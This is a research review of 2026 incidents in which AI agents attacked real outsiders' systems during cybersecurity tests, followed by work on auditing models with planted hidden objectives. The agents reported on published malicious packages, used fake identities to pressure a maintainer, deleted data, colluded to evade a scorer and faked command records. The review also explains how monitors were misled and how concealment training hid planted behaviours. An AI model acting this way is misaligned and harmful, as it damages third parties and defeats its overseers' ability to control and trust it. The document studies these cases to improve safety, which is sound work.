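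The size of the improvement is harder to determine. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in simulations by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for the earlier Mythos model. This is a far smaller improvement than in AISI's scenarios. The two sets of scenarios may differ in difficulty, or Mythos 5.1 may have recognised AISI's more easily as tests.

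The two explanations also partly overlap. Developers train models on artificial scenarios in which the right behaviour is to refuse, and a model could learn from these both to respect limits and to suspect that such scenarios are artificial. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could suppress the representation of a test in Mythos 5.1 and run the 100 scenarios again, suppressing related directions as controls. AISI did not have detailed information about the training and relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning and answers.

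### When recognition makes behaviour worse

Recognising that a situation is artificial doesn't always make a model more careful. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between suspecting an alignment test and suspecting a simulation. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than it would in use, whereas one that thinks its targets are simulated may attack because it expects no harm. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, yet it attempted more attacks than any model except Mythos 5. Its attack rate of 32% could therefore be higher than it would be against targets it believed were real.

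Järviniemi and colleagues advise operators against dismissing such attacks as play-acting, because models sometimes misidentify real situations as simulated. Mythos 5 described the real developer it attacked in July as simulated. OpenAI found that a model identified its situation as a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic.

### Recent system cards and decisions about release

Anthropic's models are recognising tests more often. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company had an AI investigator examine audit transcripts with interpretability tools, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with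 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one. A model that recognises a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have accepted, or go ahead with something it would otherwise have avoided, and both would count towards the 43%. The figure is a reason to trust the audit less, but an operator can't use it to correct the audit's results.

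Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Before the incidents, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In AISI's scenarios, however, Mythos 5 attempted attacks more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, though Opus 4.8's rate might have been higher if it had not usually run out of room for text before the exercise ended.

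A decision about release should give heavy weight to misconduct in a test, even if the model called the situation a simulation. It should give less weight to good behaviour the more often the model recognises the test. Good behaviour is stronger evidence if the developer can show that it persists when the scenario is more realistic or when the model's internal representation of being tested is suppressed. Otherwise, the case for release has to depend more on limiting what the model can access and on monitoring it in use.

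## Why AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps, running commands and reading the results. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do, but they had meant the agents to attack only practice targets.

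Investigators then had to work out why the agents went further. If an agent mistook a real company for part of the exercise, better isolation and clearer instructions might prevent a repeat. If it had good evidence that the company was real and attacked anyway, the developer also needs to change the model.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's tests asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag". The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what happened:

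- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test shut it down, then broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognising the company's name.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, downloading users' data and deleting an account.
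- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried repeatedly to abandon the task, but a fault in the test prevented this. It went on to enter an outsider's machine.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

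In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company based this on Claude's written reasoning, which often called the internet simulated. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, had already blamed a willingness to take harmful actions and "motivated reasoning", in which a reasoner interprets evidence to favour the conclusion that suits it. The September assessment calls these faults "recklessness" and "biased reasoning".

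### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to be real. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted what it saw as real at only 1% of its steps. It attributed what it saw to the simulation at 72% of steps and did not address whether it was real at the rest.

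The prompt had given Mythos 5 good reason to expect a simulation, so this gap alone doesn't prove bias. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each result was twice as likely on the real internet. After one result, the odds would still be about 50 to 1, so Mythos 5 could reasonably call that result simulated. After ten independent results, the odds would be about 10 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 went wrong by explaining away each result separately instead of weighing them together.

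Mythos 5 also became less likely to admit possible harm as the evidence for it grew, which is suspicious. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, it answered that they might about 88% of the time. This fell to near zero by the time it published the package, although signs that the internet was real had accumulated. The model also admitted possible harm more often (27% against 13%) when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

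Reruns under changed conditions are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on the model's description of itself. Researchers took the transcript up to a chosen point, edited what Mythos 5 had just seen and let it continue. When they added signs of the real internet just before it committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as before, which suggests that its belief that the internet was simulated was not the only cause of the attacks.

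An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every rerun, though in 22% of reruns Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So its view of the target made some difference, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The agents also seem to have kept going partly because they were already under way. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity came in between. An operator who gives an agent limits at the start of a long task may therefore need to repeat them.

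Anthropic also took readings from Mythos 5 with natural language autoencoders. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its environment simulated, the readings indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such readings are often wrong. Other readings described the model as building a justification for continuing, but it was writing one at the time, so they may only describe the text. Readings from a run with a simulated internet would help show how often "real" appears by mistake.

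### Different mistakes in the other models

Opus 4.7 identified its target as real in 89% of its answers, but in 75% it also claimed to have permission. It engaged with the company's system in 69% of reruns, and still did so in 67% when researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. These results support the explanation that Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed it had permission. It had little basis for the assumption, and it acknowledged this every time researchers asked who had authorised the attack.

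The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns. Its actions depended on that conclusion much more than Mythos 5's did. It always backed off when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never did when the statement was that the target was simulated. But it had also read the evidence selectively, taking 31% of the results as signs of the real internet, while a fresh copy took 66% of them that way.

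### Causes in the set-up and in training

The misconfiguration made all four attacks possible. The instructions made matters worse by saying that Claude had no internet access and by not listing the systems it could attack. The lack of a permitted way to abandon a broken task also contributed. When researchers gave the internal research model that option, the model took it in every rerun that started from the point where its target shut down.

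These faults don't explain why Mythos 5 continued after strong signs that the internet was real, so Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training but found no single one. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing around a rule, fell from 3.4% of training episodes to 2.0% during reinforcement learning, so training didn't seem to reward them consistently. Another possible cause is that Claude learned to expect simulations because so many of its training tasks are simulated.

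The best evidence concerns training that Anthropic left out, which teaches a model to respect limits, for example by setting an impossible task and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and another without them, and released the second, which employees found more usable. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale where 10 is the most biased, the copy averaged 2.8 in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the model at the midpoint. This shows that the training helps in simulations, but not that it would have prevented the real attack.

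Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the reasoning was hidden, the monitor flagged about 50%. An operator could run a monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ. The search of 9.2 million transcripts may have had the same weakness if the reviewing Claude relied on the agents' reasoning.

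Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set requirements for outside partners and expanded the training on limits, and its pre-release tests now include an exercise with no permitted solution. eWeek reports that Anthropic also paused some external cybersecurity evaluations.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

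UK AISI had deliberately provided internet access, so its incident can't be the result of accidental access. It tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm as a result. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team ended all the runs within an hour.

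The set-up encouraged the agents to look for other ways to solve the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But other runs went wrong even though the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI also did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. Neither fault explains why Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 3%, unless Mythos 5 received most of the faulty prompts.

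In August, AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this with reruns. When an agent's record of a task grows too long for the model to read at once, the program replaces earlier parts with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 corrections, for example that the maintainer had no connection to the exercise. After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 reruns with all 16 corrections. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 reruns.

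These reruns may exaggerate how readily Mythos 5 would ignore an operator, because the corrections appeared in what looked like the model's own notes, which still listed the attack among the next steps. Anthropic's single sentence about the public internet may have worked better because Anthropic put it in the latest result, whereas AISI put its corrections in a long summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns.

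As evidence of motivated reasoning, AISI cites the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never permit an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and all of them supported continuing, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes have supported stopping.

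They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this. Anthropic published its own assessment of the AISI incident on the same day in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called using fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The two explanations are compatible, since Anthropic's concerns how Mythos 5 treated the maintainer and the other concerns how the model justified that treatment. The two organisations disagree mainly about why newer models behave better, as the previous section described.

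UK AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It had searched around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI now uses a fully simulated test to look for such attacks before a model is released, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

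### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

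METR concluded that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored than in stealing the answers. One reason was that they had worked out how to generate correct flags within hours of setting up the message board, so they hardly needed stolen ones. Another was that many were confident their tasks had no legitimate solution. They were often right, because ExploitGym accidentally included some impossible tasks.

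The agents did not submit the flags because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They had concluded this from reading a paper about ExploitGym. By 10 July, most messages on the board were about ways to get around this check. This work led to the attack, because the agents hoped to find records of other runs on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. But OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

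This motive explains why the attack began better than it explains why hundreds of agents joined. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part, even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR attributes this to a belief that the research would be broadly useful and a general inclination to help other agents. One agent decided not to participate and called the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report.

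The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, and the shared software store let them do it together. Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation, since the agents knew the attack was out of scope. METR did not investigate training, but an Anthropic experiment suggests how it could contribute. In a simplified simulation of the incident, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit its scoring attacked it in 38% of runs. Training that rewards cheating can therefore produce this kind of attack in one model, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI's training did.

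### What outside investigators could see

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and the contents of the message board. OpenAI could redact non-public information and chose the period they examined, which ended before agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

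The investigators could not query the model mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI said it was unavailable to its own researchers too. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the model after telling it, for instance, that the scorer checked only the flag. If the model then didn't attack, that would be strong evidence for METR's account of the motive. Without such a test, the account depends on what the agents wrote and did. Their messages are better evidence than answers to an investigator's questions, because the agents were using them to coordinate their work.

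Agents had faked the record of at least one command in about 7% of the transcripts. METR saw only small tests of this technique but could not rule out more extensive use. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

A LessWrong reader criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing restrictive terms on it, and asked for access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. OpenAI also published its own 37-page report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. The blogger thezvi welcomed the steps OpenAI promised on training, supervision and infrastructure in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), but found little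 reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture.

METR's agreement with Anthropic allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The investigation was to last eight weeks at first, with an option to extend it. AISI has also shared its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

The evidence above about Claude's motives in Anthropic's tests comes from Anthropic itself. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of the model's reasoning. Repeating the reruns is harder because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. Checking the internal readings would require access to the model's activations.

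## Whether investigators can find a cause planted in a model

METR's account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face may be right, but nobody can check it against a known cause. For most faults that arise naturally in models, investigators can likewise collect evidence for a cause but can't look up the true one. Researchers therefore plant faults by training a model to misbehave in a particular way. They give the model to investigators who don't know what was planted, then compare the investigators' conclusions with the truth. They call this an auditing game, and it lets them count how often a method succeeds.

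### A model that aimed for high scores

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with four teams. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement to score their answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

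The model also exploited the other five. Nothing connected the 52 behaviours except the claim that reward models gave them high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general aim of getting high scores. They also trained it never to admit this.

The teams had different levels of access to the model, and one team received no training data. After investigating freely, each team learned about one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and all of them found the small part of the training data that described the errors, after which they could read the full list or ask the model for it. The team without training data failed.

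The teams found several kinds of clue. In conversation, the model suggested putting chocolate in sushi. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When investigators started its answer with a fake private note about something it should not mention, it sometimes went on to mention reward models in the note.

The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder. One researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the documents, which took 90 minutes. An ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence found the documents just as well, which weakens the apparent evidence that the autoencoder could extract knowledge the model was concealing.

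The autoencoder did better when investigators started from a symptom, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar text returns only more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

Four teams are too few to rank the methods, and the teams differed in their access to both the model and the data. Anthropic concluded that the work did not settle whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

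### Replacing the teams with agents

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have since used AI agents as investigators, and these can start afresh hundreds of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, an agent that held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

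Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. Someone who picked three of the five at random would get this right one time in ten. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behavior, so the result is little evidence that the audit would catch a model that hides what it is doing.

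Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared investigators' tools on a much larger scale. They chose 14 behaviours, ranging from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each one in four copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. Two copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the other two from documents describing it. To conceal the behaviour, they then trained one copy in each pair on answers that revealed nothing about it. The other copy got stronger concealment training, which also penalised answers that gave the behaviour away.

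The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and at the end it submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. Three of the tools changed the way the investigator questioned the model:

- text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering in a chat
- user sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message
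- prefilling, in which the investigator chooses the first words of the model's answer

In the assisted versions of these tools, another language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results together. The table gives success rates over all 56 models, with 16 audits of each.

| Investigator's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
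| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three tools without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

### What access to activations added

Five of the tools in *AuditBench* used the model's activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the milder concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and by 3.8 points on models trained on conversations.

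If each kind of model counts equally, the average gain from the five tools is close to zero. Much of this is due to steering towards honesty, which often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. The other four tools raised the success rate by about three points on average, compared with 16 to 22.5 points for the assisted questioning tools.

So access to activations helped investigators much less than skilled questioning did. But no investigator had both, so the benchmark does not show how much access to activations would add to skilled questioning. An investigator with assisted prompts and an activation oracle might find behaviours that neither tool reveals alone.

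Results varied a lot between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Investigators with chat alone found this in one of 16 audits, those with a sparse autoencoder in eight, and those with an activation oracle in 14. Those using assisted prefilling or text completion did slightly better, with 15 each. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the activation tools helped investigators find this, but those using assisted user sampling found it in 15 of 16 audits on one model and 14 of 16 on another. When these two models wrote the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

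The investigator often failed to use the right clue even when a tool produced it. For example, one model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Investigators given unassisted text completion did not try it in two thirds of their audits. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between finding clues and using them to narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a stronger investigator would probably get more from the same tools.

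The highest scores also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault can reproduce similar text when it continues raw text, but a model with a natural fault may not have been trained on any such documents. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, the average success rate over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

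### Finding the cause without the training data

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that aimed for high scores. The three successful human teams had relied on its training data. Earlier auditing agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about reward-model errors, but failed with one that had never processed them. The researchers asked whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, could reveal the cause without those documents.

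Anthropic trained the new autoencoder only on general text and gave it to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of the model's activations during the answer, and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with these descriptions found the cause in 12% to 15% of audits. Agents without the descriptions succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

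This is good evidence that activations can reveal a cause that questioning usually misses. But the researchers knew to read the layer just before the middle of the model, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors there. An investigator of an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose, and readings from a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. After comparing the marks with their own judgement, the researchers had also revised their marking rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This may have been fair, but it favoured agents with such evidence.

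A success rate of 15% could still be useful if an operator can run many audits. If ten independent audits each have a 15% chance of finding the cause, at least one will find it about 80% of the time. If each has a 3% chance, that falls to 26%. With a natural fault, though, someone would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

When agents could search the original pretraining data, the readings gave no benefit. Agents searched for "reward model" and found the documents there almost at once. They did worse when they also had the data from later training, because they expected the fault to come from that data and searched it first. In that case, the readings helped. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test.

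*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more complete success under easier conditions. The researchers gave two open models three hidden objectives each, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They removed from the activations whatever they could explain with features shared by a group of reference models, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the remainder. Some of its features responded to passages that named the dessert. Suppressing the features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of test answers to zero. However, the researchers chose the features by comparing prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that didn't, and an investigator could do this only after noticing the behaviour.

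### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a model on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, easily interpreted part of the model's activations. Faults that develop gradually over months of varied training may not produce such a compact change, so success rates on planted faults could overstate how often investigators would find these faults.

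The size of the error is unknown. Karvonen and colleagues note that results on planted faults can vary significantly with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to natural behaviour. *AuditBench* supports the point about training methods. Success averaged 51.3% on its easiest group of models and 22.2% on its hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

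Some natural faults, like planted ones, have a single cause that investigators can find. Claude's replies in Russian apparently came from a specific set of malformed training examples, which researchers could find by searching. ChatGPT's references to goblins are less like a planted fault, because a reward, a system prompt and recycled answers all seem to have contributed. When Mythos 5 attacked real systems, Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single one. A game modelled on that case would have no short answer for a grader to mark as right.

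Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers trained the *AuditBench* models not to admit to their behaviour, whereas many natural faults, like the goblins, are easy to see. The difficulty with those is explaining them, which a benchmark that scores investigators on finding hidden behaviour doesn't measure.

### The dispute over full understanding

These results bear on a disagreement about what interpretability research should try to achieve. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people need to understand powerful AI systems before they transform society. He hoped that by 2027 researchers could reliably detect most of a model's problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, and compared this goal to a brain scan. He cited the four-team game as an encouraging sign.

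Amodei's argument is most persuasive for a model that recognises tests, because a scan of its computations would not depend on its cooperation. But no tool in the benchmarks comes close to being a reliable scan. Success rates of 12% to 15% are useful progress, but they were achieved on a well-studied model with a layer chosen in advance. Activation tools also helped least on the models with the strongest concealment training, where his argument most depends on them.

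Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against the mechanistic programme a month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compared neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour people can't explain by tracking each small part. They thought any account of a huge model short enough for a person to follow would leave out too much. They recommended working from the top down, by studying and controlling patterns across a model's activations that correspond to properties such as honesty.

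The weak results for sparse autoencoders and the logit lens in *AuditBench* fit their criticism, but their alternative did not clearly do better. Steering towards honesty, a top-down method of the kind they favour, had the lowest overall success rate reported for any tool. The other kind of steering, based on answers that admitted to the behaviour, was one of the two best activation tools. The benchmark therefore gives no general reason to prefer studying large patterns over studying small parts.

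### DeepMind's turn to practical problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a position between these two in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on problems that matter directly for safety. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already concluded that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him.

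The team drew its main lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of features, but couldn't say what a better score would let anyone do. It learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison in which simple probes on raw activations detected harmful requests better than probes on autoencoder features. The team now recommends starting with a task whose result would show real progress, and trying the simplest method first.

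They model this approach on Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misconduct in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, but rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's representation of being tested. The researchers found this without a complete account of the model.

*AuditBench* is the kind of practical test that the DeepMind team wants, and its results favour simple methods. It also shows that a practical test can mislead researchers as badly as a reconstruction score if it differs from the real problem in an important way. A laboratory that tested its tools only on models trained on documents would have judged assisted text completion excellent and activation tools worthwhile, but both judgements are wrong for models trained on conversations.

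Critics of the new approach worry about the research it will discourage. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that methods will survive because they beat a behavioural baseline and not because they improve understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post adds that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. The DeepMind researchers accept that more ambitious work might succeed with time and don't want it to stop. The benchmarks can't settle this part of the dispute, because they measure what tools can do now.

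### Whether neurons are already readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that full understanding of neural networks may be much closer than either side had assumed. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders because single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata attributed these seemingly unrelated responses mostly to poor tools and to fixable flaws in the design of early networks.

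His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which he and others had first studied such neurons. They had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When he retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He argues that many responses that seem unrelated extend one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself",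 which doesn't contain "iy".

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons' activity is sparse and predictable and that short descriptions can capture it. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) writes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. The blogger finds the work convincing in many respects but points out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to the leading laboratories' unpublished designs.

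Other researchers are more sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review, paraphrases two of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

The two percentages measure different things, so both could be roughly right. Cammarata counts neurons with a describable job, and a person could describe every neuron in a model without knowing how they combine to produce a particular answer. He also warns that his figure depends on what counts as one job rather than several, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

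*AuditBench* gives a reason to doubt that readable parts would be enough for an investigator to find a planted fault. In the case of the faked programming solutions, the autoencoder's features were easy to read and relevant to the fault, but the investigator still didn't find it. Better descriptions of neurons wouldn't solve that problem. However, the benchmark did not include a tool based on single neurons, and adding one would be a fair test of whether Cammarata's descriptions help investigators more than autoencoder features do.

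### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to understand models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (published on 3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two practical aims are to monitor models for misconduct that doesn't appear in their writing and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

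Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Developers also have to explain publicly what went wrong after incidents like the attacks on real systems, and the explanation often depends on what the model was representing when it acted.

The benchmarks only partly support this plan. Barez and colleagues reviewed the evidence in November and concluded that current tools such as activation oracles give investigating agents no clear gains. The main exception is the test with natural language autoencoders, which concerned a root cause.

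Neither kind of result closely matches the work Lindsey describes. An *AuditBench* investigator starts with no known symptom and has to guess what might be wrong. Someone investigating an incident starts with a transcript of the misconduct and can rerun it with changes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. That is an easier starting point, and it resembles the omelette case, in which autoencoder features led from the symptom to its cause and a search of the training data did not. Monitoring differs from both because the developer usually knows which kinds of misconduct to look for and needs few false alarms over millions of conversations.

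Researchers could test the plan more directly by collecting natural faults whose causes have since been confirmed, such as Claude's replies in Russian, which came from mismatched training data. They could then give one group of new investigators only the original transcripts, give another group access to activations as well, and count how many in each group find the cause.
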